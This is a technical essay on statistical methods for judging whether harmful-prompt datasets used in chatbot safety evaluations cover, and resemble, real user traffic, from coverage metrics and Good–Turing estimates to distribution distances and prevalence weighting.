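The radius can also change which dataset looks better. The clumped set has the highest coverage at radius 0 and the even set has the highest at radius 1, while all three have full coverage at radius 9. One sensible way to choose a radius is to have people judge whether pairs of prompts at various distances ask for the same thing. Reporting coverage at several radii would show how much the results depend on that choice. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85. That threshold would make a very strict radius, since a reference prompt would count as covered only if the dataset contained something close to a copy.

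The uncovered prompts are often more useful than the percentage. Reading them shows a developer what to add, which a diversity score can't do.

### Precision and recall

A dataset could reach full coverage by including prompts about everything, relevant or not. Precision and recall therefore measure relevance and coverage separately. Precision is the share of the dataset that falls within the region occupied by the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that falls within the region occupied by the dataset.

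Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted a version of these measures from image generation to text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw equally large random samples from the dataset and the reference set. They used 4,000 texts from each.
2. Embed the texts, then compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions while keeping 90% of their variance.
3. Draw a ball around each text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. They used k = 4. The balls together form the set's region.
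4. Count the dataset texts inside the reference region (precision) and the reference texts inside the dataset region (recall).

They tried this on news articles, with world news and sport as the reference. A set containing only world news had low recall, and a set that added business and technology had low precision. An existing score that reduces the comparison to a single number was about the same for both sets. For harmful prompts, low recall would mean that the dataset is missing some of the target's harms, and low precision would mean that it includes harms outside the target.

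Both scores depend on the settings and the reference texts. They approach 1 as k increases. They levelled off only when each set had around 3,000 texts, far more than the 400 or so prompts in HarmBench. Scores from five other encoders had correlations of 0.67 to 0.99 with the originals, so some encoders could probably change the ranking of similar datasets. Drawing a new reference sample changed precision about five times as much as drawing a new sample of the texts under test, so Le Bronnec and colleagues recommend using the same reference texts in every comparison.

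### Outliers, and the density and coverage measures

Recall has a serious flaw, because a few remote prompts, such as failed generations, can make a dataset appear to reach the whole target. With k = 1, the ball around the wide set's prompt at 0 extends to the next prompt, at 30. That ball contains all ten reference prompts, so recall is 100%. The clumped set has balls of radius 1 and a recall of 60%.

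Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, fixed this by drawing the balls around the reference items instead:

coverage = share of reference items whose ball contains at least one dataset item

density = average number of reference balls that contain a dataset item ÷ k

In the example, every reference prompt has a neighbour at distance 1, so with k = 1 the wide set scores 20%, the even set 90% and the clumped set 60%. Density, which replaces precision, gives more weight to items in crowded parts of the reference set and can exceed 1.

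Naeem and colleagues tested the measures on artificial points and images. When both samples came from the same distribution, precision and recall should have been close to 1 but were 0.68 and 0.67. Density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Adding outliers to two sets of generated images raised recall by more than 11% and 15%, but coverage by less than 2%. They also gradually shifted a set of handwritten digits towards zeros. Recall barely changed until zeros made up 90% of the set, while coverage fell steadily. Coverage therefore seems an improvement over recall for harmful prompts, where one template or topic can easily dominate a dataset.

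Another advantage is that they could calculate what a perfectly representative dataset would score. For large sets, with N reference items and M dataset items, it is about:

expected coverage = 1 − (N ÷ (M + N))^k

With k = 5, this expected coverage is 0.97 when the dataset and reference set are the same size, but only 0.38 when the dataset has 400 prompts and the reference set has 4,000. A small test set with 35% coverage of a large chat log could therefore cover it almost as well as a random sample of the same size would. Adding prompts to a dataset never lowers its coverage, so comparing datasets of different sizes mostly favors the larger one.

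The remedy can make a rare harm seem covered when the dataset contains nothing similar, because an isolated reference prompt is far from its nearest neighbours and so gets a large ball. If the reference set in the example had an eleventh prompt at 39, its ball would have a radius of 30, and the wide set's prompt at 60 would count as covering it. Using a fixed radius avoids this problem. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which unusual reference items also inflate density, and proposes limiting the size of the balls.

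Coverage still depends on the encoder. Naeem and colleagues scored computer-generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to images. Coverage was 0.02 with an encoder trained on photographs and 0.65 with an untrained one, and the higher score reflected the recordings better. Harmful prompts in slang, code or a language that is rare in the encoder's training data could cause similar errors, as could the text wrapped around adversarial requests.

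### Filling a grid

Coverage can also be measured with categories instead of distances. The usual way to account for phrasing is to make a grid of harms by styles of asking and count the cells that contain at least one prompt.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use such a grid to steer automatic generation. Their method is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for the best item of each type instead of the best item overall. The grid's 100 cells combine ten risk categories with ten styles. A language model writes a candidate prompt for a chosen cell. The candidate stays if the cell is empty or if a second model judges it more effective than the prompt already there. The result is up to 100 prompts, one per cell.

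A grid is a stricter measure of coverage than two separate lists. Ten prompts along the diagonal of a ten-by-ten grid would include every harm and every style but fill only 10% of the cells. The stricter measure is useful if a chatbot refuses a harm in most styles but not in one. However, grids grow quickly. Adding a third feature with ten values would raise the number of prompts needed to fill the grid from 100 to 1,000.

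A full grid can still omit an important harm or style because, as with any fixed taxonomy, someone chooses the rows and columns in advance. A full cell may also hold only one prompt, and a single request for a fake invoice is little evidence of how a chatbot handles fraud in general. *Rainbow Teaming* keeps one prompt per cell by design, so its grid can't show variety within a cell.

Prompts can also end up in the wrong cell. The program chooses the cell before the prompt exists and doesn't classify the finished prompt, because Samvelyan and colleagues considered classifiers unreliable for this. One of their measures of success would expose some misplaced prompts, because it requires the chatbot's answer to violate the assigned risk category, but it doesn't check the style. A developer who reports grid coverage should have people check a sample of cells, and should also report how many cells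 contain at least five or ten prompts.

### Coverage inside the tested model

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage using the tested chatbot's internal representation of each prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The method takes hidden states from the middle layers for a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, finds the 64 directions along which those states vary most, and treats each direction as a safety concept. Any other prompt then gets a score for each direction.

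RACC has six criteria. Cluster coverage divides the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and measures the share of clusters that are the closest one to at least one test prompt. Concept-pair coverage is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions for which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold on both directions. A single prompt that scores above the threshold on 24 directions covers 276 pairs. The other four criteria are based on single directions, their strength, and prompts far from the centre of any cluster.

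To validate the criteria, Wei and colleagues started with a set of plain harmful prompts and made controlled changes. A good measure should rise when they add new harmful prompts, and barely move when they add rewordings or harmless prompts. These are the average changes for three chatbots, with prompts from a dataset called ORBench-Toxic:

| Prompts added | Cluster coverage | Concept-pair coverage |
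|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts from the same source | +13.2% | +7.3% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +4.9% | +5.3% |
| Harmless prompts | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the chatbot | +26.8% | +11.1% |

Cluster coverage behaves roughly as it should. Concept-pair coverage does less well here, since rewordings raised it almost as much as new prompts did, though on SORRY-Bench rewordings raised it by only 0.7%, compared with 6.0% for new prompts. Older criteria that count active neurons did far worse, rising 43% on average when the researchers added harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset to ORBench-Toxic.

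Two further tests support the measure. Among sets of 100 prompts, cluster coverage was 72% higher for a set with ten harm categories than for one with two. Coverage fell by 42% when the test prompts came from different categories than the calibration prompts. The second result shows that RACC's target is the calibration set. RACC measures how much of the space spanned by those 100 prompts a dataset reaches, so a harm missing from the calibration set may not count at all.

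One case study is less reassuring because the prompt that covered the most concept pairs, a question about how the chatbot protects user data from hackers, seems harmless. Evidently, a prompt doesn't have to be harmful to activate many directions at once.

Each score also applies only to the model used to compute it. For plain prompts from SORRY-Bench, concept-pair coverage was 0.45 on Vicuna, 0.48 on Llama 2 and 1.00 on Qwen 2.5. Once a score reaches 1.00, it can't reflect any further improvement. Part of the difference may come from using the same threshold for models whose hidden states have different scales. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 4.0 lowered one set's score on Vicuna from 0.77 to 0.15. Wei and colleagues give a method for deriving thresholds from the calibration set, but a developer would still have to recompute coverage for each new model. That requires access to hidden states,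 which most commercial chatbots don't provide. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

RACC seems most useful for choosing which prompts to run on a particular model. It is less suitable for describing a published dataset, because the same prompts would get a different score on each model.

### Comparing sets of different sizes

Larger datasets tend to contain more kinds of request simply because they are larger. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species counts from large and small samples. Their solution, called rarefaction, is to calculate how many kinds a random subset of a fixed size would contain:

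expected kinds in n prompts = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) ÷ C(N, n)]

N is the number of prompts in the whole set, Nᵢ is the number of prompts of kind i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random subset misses kind i, and the sum runs over all kinds.

The earlier set of 100 prompts has 95 requests for rumours and one prompt of each of five other kinds. A random sample of ten always includes a rumour request and has a 10% chance of including each of the other five prompts, so it has 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 kinds on average. The ten-prompt set, with nine essay requests and one request for a forged note, has two kinds. The rumour set therefore has more kinds in total, six against two, but fewer on average when the sets are compared at ten prompts each.

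Repeating the calculation for every n gives a curve. If it is still rising steeply at the full size of the set, more prompts from the same source would probably add new kinds. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the source has no new kinds left. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that slower discovery doesn't mean nothing is left to find, and cites a study of Shakespeare's vocabulary whose models were consistent with at least 35,000 words he knew but never used in his surviving works.

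The same averaging works for phrasing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) put each harmful request in five forms with the same meaning and measured what share of the failures found by the five forms together would be found with fewer. One form found 53% on average, two found 73%, three 85% and four 93%. A grid with one prompt per cell could miss failures in the same way. The paper notes that the curve describes only these five forms. It has to reach 100% at five, even if a sixth form would reveal more failures.

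### Estimating what is still unseen

Rarefaction works only with the kinds already in a dataset. To estimate how much lies outside it, one can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of Good's work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is:

unseen share = number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of items in the sample

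This is the estimated probability that the next item will be of a new kind. The idea is that if many kinds appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many others.

Suppose a researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the harmful requests a chatbot receives, and finds 30 kinds, 12 of them only once. The unseen share is 12/200, or 6%, so the 30 kinds account for about 94% of harmful requests. The 6% could consist of one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones. A related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower estimate of the number of missing kinds, using the number seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

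missing kinds ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 · f₂)

If six kinds appeared twice, this gives 144/12 = 12 missing kinds, for a total of at least 42.

A kind with one example may be nearly as poorly tested as a kind with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to the total share of all kinds with fewer than a minimum number of examples. This figure would be more relevant for a safety filter that needs ten examples to learn a harm.

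Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, tested the basic estimate on an artificial population with 20 equally common software defects:

| Sample size | Average estimate | True unseen share | Samples where the estimate was not too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
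| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

They recommend the estimate as a cautious upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. This is misleading for a single small sample, since the estimate was too low almost half the time at a sample size of 25.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that shows roughly how many prompts a firm conclusion requires. With 95% confidence, the error of an estimate from n prompts is at most 1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 ÷ n). For 200 prompts that is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee is almost meaningless for an estimate of 6%. For 10,000 prompts it is 5 points. Typical errors are much smaller, because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, but an estimate from a few hundred prompts reported without an error range still deserves little confidence.

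### When the estimate fails

Good–Turing assumes that every item is an independent random draw from the population of interest, which is often untrue of harmful-prompt datasets. If someone adds a copy of each of the 200 prompts, no kind appears only once and the estimate drops from 6% to 0%, although the copies contain no new information. If a user's script instead adds 200 prompts from one template, all of a kind already seen, the estimate halves to 12/400, or 3%, because the formula counts one person's decision as 200 separate draws. Zheng and colleagues found clusters like this in their chat log.

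Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because it can reduce a common request to a single example, which makes the estimate too high. Sampling one prompt per user would be better if the log identifies users.

Deliberately balanced datasets violate the assumption completely. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, so the estimate is 0%. For a list with one example per category, it would be 100%. Both numbers reflect only the designers' choices. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against applying the formula to a curated list for this reason.

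The estimate also applies to the process that produced the sample. For a generated set, it gives the chance that the generator's next prompt will be of a new kind. If a generator writes only about theft and fraud, the estimate will soon fall to near zero, even if users ask about many other harms.

The unseen share also depends on how kinds are defined. Grouped by topic, toy set B has four kinds with two prompts each, so its unseen share is 0%. If each distinct wording counts as a kind, all eight prompts are different kinds and the share is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect on real text, where the estimate stayed near 100% under a fine-grained grouping because almost every item was its own kind.

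Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address two of these difficulties in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They study when a developer has tested an AI system enough that a new kind of failure is unlikely. Their method can correct for a test sample that differs from real use by weighting each discovery by its task's share of real use divided by that task's share of the test. Suppose a test for the school chatbot takes equal numbers of prompts from the six kinds of request. Essay requests make up 90% of traffic but only a sixth of the test, so a new variety of essay request gets a weight of 5.4, and a new variety of forged note gets 0.12.

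The method from Li, Hays and colleagues also allows for repeated checking. A developer who recalculates the ordinary estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. The method replaces that estimate with an upper bound designed to hold at all steps simultaneously. Their experiments use a 95% confidence level.

This protection requires a lot of data. One test of the method used 5,001 recorded sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures had been grouped into 538 categories. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained a failure, so the chance that a session would show a new kind of failure was no more than about 21% at the start. Showing that this chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A harmful-prompt dataset with a few hundred entries could not support such a claim, even if every prompt were an independent draw. The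 weighting also requires knowing how common each kind of request is in real use, which few developers of public datasets can observe directly.

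## Distance from real chatbot traffic

A dataset can contain every kind of request in a chat log and still get the proportions badly wrong, as the set with 95 requests for rumours does for the school chatbot. Distance measures sum up such differences in one number by comparing category labels or embeddings. Most can't distinguish a dataset of prompts that no user would write from one that covers only a small part of what users do write.

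### Comparing category shares

If someone has labelled both collections with the same categories, a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ · H(P) − ½ · H(Q), where M = ½ · P + ½ · Q

P and Q are the two lists of category shares, M is their average, and H is the entropy of a list. The divergence is 0 for identical lists and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for lists with no category in common. Some papers use natural logarithms, which lowers the maximum to 0.69, and some report the square root of the divergence.

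The school chatbot's traffic is 90% essay requests and 2% each of the other five kinds. These are the divergences of several sets from it:

| Set | Divergence from the traffic |
|---|---|
| Ten essay requests | 0.05 |
| Nine essay requests and one for a forged note | 0.06 |
| Equal numbers of all six kinds | 0.44 |
| Toy set B | 0.79 |
| 95 requests for rumours, one for each other kind | 0.83 |
| Ten prompts on matters outside school | 1.00 |

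The set of only essay requests is closest to real traffic. Replacing one of its ten prompts with a request for a forged note moves the set slightly further away, because such requests then make up 10% of the set but only 2% of the traffic.

A random sample of the traffic would also score above 0, since a category that makes up 2% of the traffic can't make up exactly 2% of ten prompts. A divergence therefore needs a baseline. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which tests how well language models imitate users, reports a baseline divergence for real users of 0.039 on one task and 0.029 on another, so a simulator that scored 0.04 would be about as close as anyone could expect. For a prompt dataset, the equivalent is to draw random samples of the same size from the traffic and measure their divergence from the rest.

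### Comparing embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no categories:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are prompts from the traffic, y and y′ are prompts from the dataset, and k is a similarity function called a kernel. The first two terms are the average similarities within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. The linear kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, which equals cosine similarity if the embeddings have length 1. With this kernel, MMD is the distance between the two average embeddings, so it misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. A Gaussian kernel counts two prompts as similar only if they are roughly within a chosen distance of each other, and can in principle detect any difference between two distributions.

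The Wasserstein distance between two collections of points is how far, on average, one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other. If the collections are the same size and lie on a line, it is easy to compute by sorting both, pairing their points in order and averaging the gaps. The sliced Wasserstein distance extends this to embeddings by projecting them onto many random lines and averaging the distances found on each.

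Suppose four traffic prompts lie on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 6:

| Dataset | Positions | MMD, linear kernel | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, in the middle | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow, at one end | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 |

Every position in the two narrow sets also occurs in the traffic, and none of the shifted set's positions do. Yet the narrow set at one end is the furthest from the traffic on both measures, so a large distance doesn't prove that a dataset contains requests users don't make. Precision, defined in the section on coverage, is a better check because it measures how much of the dataset falls inside the region that the traffic occupies.

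### MAUVE

MAUVE was designed for comparing machine-written text with human text, and combines clustering with a comparison of shares:

1. Embed both collections and cluster them together. The share of each collection in each cluster gives two histograms, P and Q.
2. Form mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
3. For each mixture, compute exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), where c is a constant and KL(P‖R) = Σ p · log(p/r). This sum is large when clusters that are common in P are rare in R.
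4. Plot the pairs of values as a curve. The area under it is the score.

Unlike the other measures, MAUVE is higher for collections that are closer together, with a maximum of 1.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used it to compare different parts of a single chat log. The log was WildChat, a million conversations with OpenAI's models that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published in a paper of that name. Each comparison used 1,000 English prompts from each side:

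| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the log | 0.96 |
| Users who differ in when they joined or how much they write | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different places, such as California and Tokyo | 0.05 |

Real traffic evidently doesn't follow a single distribution. A harmful-prompt set that scored 0.54 against one month of this log would be about as close to that month as other months are. The score for places is so low that a few users may be responsible. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent templated prompts, and one such user could dominate the sample from a small region.

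The scores were also a poor guide to how much the differences mattered. Seegmiller and Preum compared models trained on the part of the log used for testing with models trained on a different part. The mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the parts differed in time. They lost 88% and won 2% when the parts came from different user groups, although the groups were slightly closer than the periods by MAUVE. Some of this gap may exist because the training data for the time comparisons covered overlapping months.

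### Training a classifier to tell two sets apart

Another approach is to mix equal numbers of prompts from both collections, train a classifier to guess where each came from, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means that it can't tell them apart. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) gives the link between accuracy and distance:

total variation = 2 · (accuracy of the best possible classifier − ½)

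Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. It is 0.73 between the school traffic and the set with equal numbers of all six kinds. The best classifier guesses "traffic" for essay requests and "dataset" for everything else, which is right 87% of the time. A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy on a large enough test gives only a lower bound on the distance.

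This test is sensitive to trivial differences. If every prompt in a dataset ended with a full stop and no user prompt did, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy even if the prompts asked for the same things. Reading the traffic prompts it misclassifies as dataset prompts is probably more informative than the accuracy. The test also needs a baseline. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) splits one set of safety prompts in half and reports how well a classifier ranks prompts from one half above those from the other. The scores were 0.503 and 0.512 with two encoders, where 0.5 is chance.

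The mix of harmful and harmless prompts affects all these measures. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own tests, which compare mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference, so an alarm can reflect the change in mix as well as any change in wording. Comparing a benchmark of harmful prompts with a whole chat log has the same problem, because most chatbot prompts are harmless.

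### AdvBench and HarmBench against a chat log

Bandana Kaur made this comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), using all 520 AdvBench prompts, 400 HarmBench prompts and 9,089 opening queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur represented the texts in two ways. One was TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to distinctive ones, and the other was the encoder MiniLM. The average similarities were:

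| Pairs compared | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the prompts in the user log. MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance (averaged over 500 random lines) also separated the benchmarks from the log. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, which seems right.

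A benchmark could show this gap even if every prompt in it were a real user query. Suppose that 29% of user queries were on the benchmark's subject, and that each had a similarity of 0.19 to the others in that group and 0 to all other queries. A benchmark drawn at random from that 29% would have a self-similarity of 0.19 and a similarity to the whole log of 0.29 × 0.19, or 0.055, which are the figures Kaur found with MiniLM. A share of 4% would be enough if queries on other subjects had a similarity of 0.05 to the benchmark instead of 0.

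Kaur doesn't report the traffic's self-similarity (the average similarity between two user queries), which would take one more line of code to compute. With a linear kernel and the MiniLM figures, squared MMD is 0.19 plus that number minus 0.11. If the traffic's self-similarity were 0.055, the same as the average similarity between a benchmark prompt and a query, the gap would reflect only how narrow the benchmarks are. If it were 0.15, the benchmarks would be unusually far from what users write.

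The other distances are also hard to interpret. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the log. Kaur takes this as a sign that both sample a narrow and partly redundant region, but if they overlapped much, they would probably be closer to each other than to the log. There is also no baseline distance between two random samples of the log, which would show how much of these distances is noise.

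Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't measure how far a benchmark is from real attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to what attackers write, which is what its designers intend.

### Which traffic to compare with

Which traffic a dataset should resemble depends on its purpose. To estimate how often a filter raises false alarms, the dataset should resemble all traffic, since most of the messages a filter sees are harmless. To estimate how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests in ordinary use, it should resemble the harmful part of the traffic. To test resistance to determined misuse, it should resemble deliberate attacks, which may be a small and unusual part of the harmful requests.

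AI companies have real chatbot traffic, so they can use more than one reference. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate evaluations with "challenging" and "representative" prompts. The challenging prompts come from Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI describes as representative of difficult examples from its production data, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it called the same kind of set representative of production data, but noted that it was designed to be harder than the older test.

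OpenAI can estimate that rate more directly by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes. In a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by at least half. It doesn't need a distance measure because the prompts come from real traffic. But AI companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges, so most people who want to check a dataset have to rely on public logs.

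A reference set of deliberate attacks is the hardest to obtain. Kaur knows of no large public collection and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. In WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, Zhao and colleagues found seven well-known attack templates 9,845 times, about once per hundred conversations. Many were exact copies of texts circulating online, and 211 users accounted for all 3,903 uses of the most common one. A benchmark's distance from these attacks would mostly measure how closely it resembles seven templates. Removing the copies would make the reference more varied, but it would no longer reflect how often people use each template.

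### How filters, demo sites and consent shape the logs

Selecting the harmful part of a log usually requires an automatic filter, and different filters flag different messages. Zhao and colleagues ran two filters on WildChat. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked examples by hand, most of the messages that only one filter had flagged were toxic. Two reference sets built from this log, one with each filter, would have fewer than half of their combined messages in common.

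Filters also determine which harms a reference set can contain. The breakdowns for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M use five of OpenAI's categories: sexual content, violence, harassment, hate and self-harm. None of these is meant to catch fraud, hacking or copyright violations. HarmBench would look far from such a reference set partly because the filter misses much of what HarmBench tests, no matter how often users ask for it.

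Public logs also come from unusual services. WildChat gave users free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page, without requiring an account. Zhao and colleagues warn that many of these users probably worked in IT, that links on Reddit may have brought in particular communities, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some may have come because they had little money or lived where ChatGPT is banned. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers trying out new models.

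Consent probably also affects what a log contains. WildChat's users had to accept two notices before they could type anything, which may have put off people with something to hide. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to publish. OpenAI's filter flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. The logs also differ in date and in the models they include, but a 38-fold difference suggests that how a log was collected can matter more than anything else about it. Zheng and colleagues also tried to remove conversations with personal information, which probably removed some requests to violate someone's privacy.

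Corrections are possible only if the log records enough information. *RAW* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, so researchers can't limit the influence of one prolific user or one unusual week. WildChat has timestamps and scrambled IP addresses, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in a newer version had only one conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in activity after September 2024, much of it apparently not real conversation, and uses only data from before then. WildChat changed so much in its first year that data this old may not be a reliable guide to what people type in late 2026.

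### Weighting results by prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real traffic that falls into a given harm category. Instead of changing the dataset to match the traffic, one can keep it as it is and weight the results. Yu and colleagues propose:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This estimates how often a chatbot receives and answers a harmful request of a given kind. They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. The last column here applies their formula to the other numbers in each row:

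| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results don't follow from the formula. The paper's appendix gives a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, with results of 0.0115 and 0.0012, which do follow. The main table seems to have swapped the two rows' refusal rates and results but not their prevalences. If the appendix is right, the most frequent problem is sexual content, at about one query in 87, a figure the main text wrongly gives for violence.

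The general point holds despite the error. The calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000, even though the refusal rates, between 0.81 and 0.98, look similar. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present the exercise as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

The prevalence of hate and toxicity includes the 0.14% that the filter labelled hate but not the 0.70% it labelled harassment. Including harassment would raise that category's result up to sixfold. All the prevalences depend on a filter that may miss most harmful messages, and may miss more in some categories than in others.

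The formula also assumes that a chatbot refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's. WildChat's sexual content may consist largely of requests for erotic stories, while the sexual prompts in a benchmark based on regulations and company policies may be quite different. Weighting corrects the proportions between categories but not any differences between real and benchmark requests within a category.

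### What matching the traffic would leave out

Yu and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to prevalence. Aggregate scores would then be easier to interpret, but rare harms would almost disappear. Suppose a set of 1,000 harmful prompts matched the proportions that OpenAI's filter found in WildChat:

| Category | Prompts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 779 |
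| Violence | 104 |
| Harassment | 92 |
| Hate | 18 |
| Self-harm | 7 |

The effective number of categories would be 2.1 out of 5. Even if the seven self-harm prompts were independent random draws, a chatbot's handling all of them well would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 35% of such requests. With 200 prompts in each category, a perfect result would lower that limit to 1.5%.

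Rarer harms would usually be absent. A random sample would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a harm that makes up one in 10,000 harmful requests. Replaying real traffic has a similar limit. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI's method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

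Frequency alone is also a poor guide to importance. By Yu and colleagues' formula, Claude 3 Haiku answers roughly 1,000 harmful requests about sexual content for each one about self-harm. The two categories would deserve equal attention if a failure on self-harm were 1,000 times as serious as one on sexual content. That ratio may be too high or too low, but someone has to judge it, and matching a dataset to real traffic means treating all failures as equally serious.

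It therefore seems better to collect enough prompts in every category and apply the weights afterwards. Suppose a test of the school chatbot has 20 prompts of each of the six kinds, and the chatbot fails on ten requests for forged notes and one request of every other kind. Its unweighted failure rate is 12.5%. Weighted by prevalence, the rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% + 0.08 × 5%, or 5.9%. The weighted figure estimates how often the chatbot fails in use, although 90% of the weight is on a category with only 20 prompts, the essay requests. The results for each category also show the problem with forged notes, whereas a sample of 120 prompts drawn in proportion to traffic would include only two or three requests for them.

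### When a filter trained on one set fails on another

If a filter works on one collection but fails on another, that is indirect evidence that the two differ. Lin and colleagues provided an early example in 2023 with ToxicChat, their human-labelled sample of queries to the Vicuna demo. They trained the same small language model separately on each of six older toxicity datasets and on half of ToxicChat, then tested every version on the other half of ToxicChat.

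The versions trained on older datasets had F1 scores between 0 and 51.6, while the one trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1. Some of the older datasets were much larger than ToxicChat, so size does not explain the gap. The best older dataset was ConvAbuse, which consists of abuse directed at conversational systems and so is closest to ToxicChat's setting. Training on all six older datasets together gave 42.7, less than ConvAbuse alone.

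Different labelling standards could produce the same result. A filter learns what its dataset's labellers considered toxic, so if ToxicChat's labellers used a different standard, the filter would make mistakes even if the prompts in both datasets were identical. The experiment can't separate this from a difference in what people wrote. It also compares ToxicChat mostly with comments and other text from outside chatbots, not with the harmful-prompt datasets that researchers have built since.

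Newer filters do better on ToxicChat, and the largest Qwen filter scores 82.8 in loose mode. But ToxicChat has been public for years, and developers now train on it. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, uses it for both training and testing. A high score on ToxicChat therefore no longer shows that training on other data prepares a filter for real queries.

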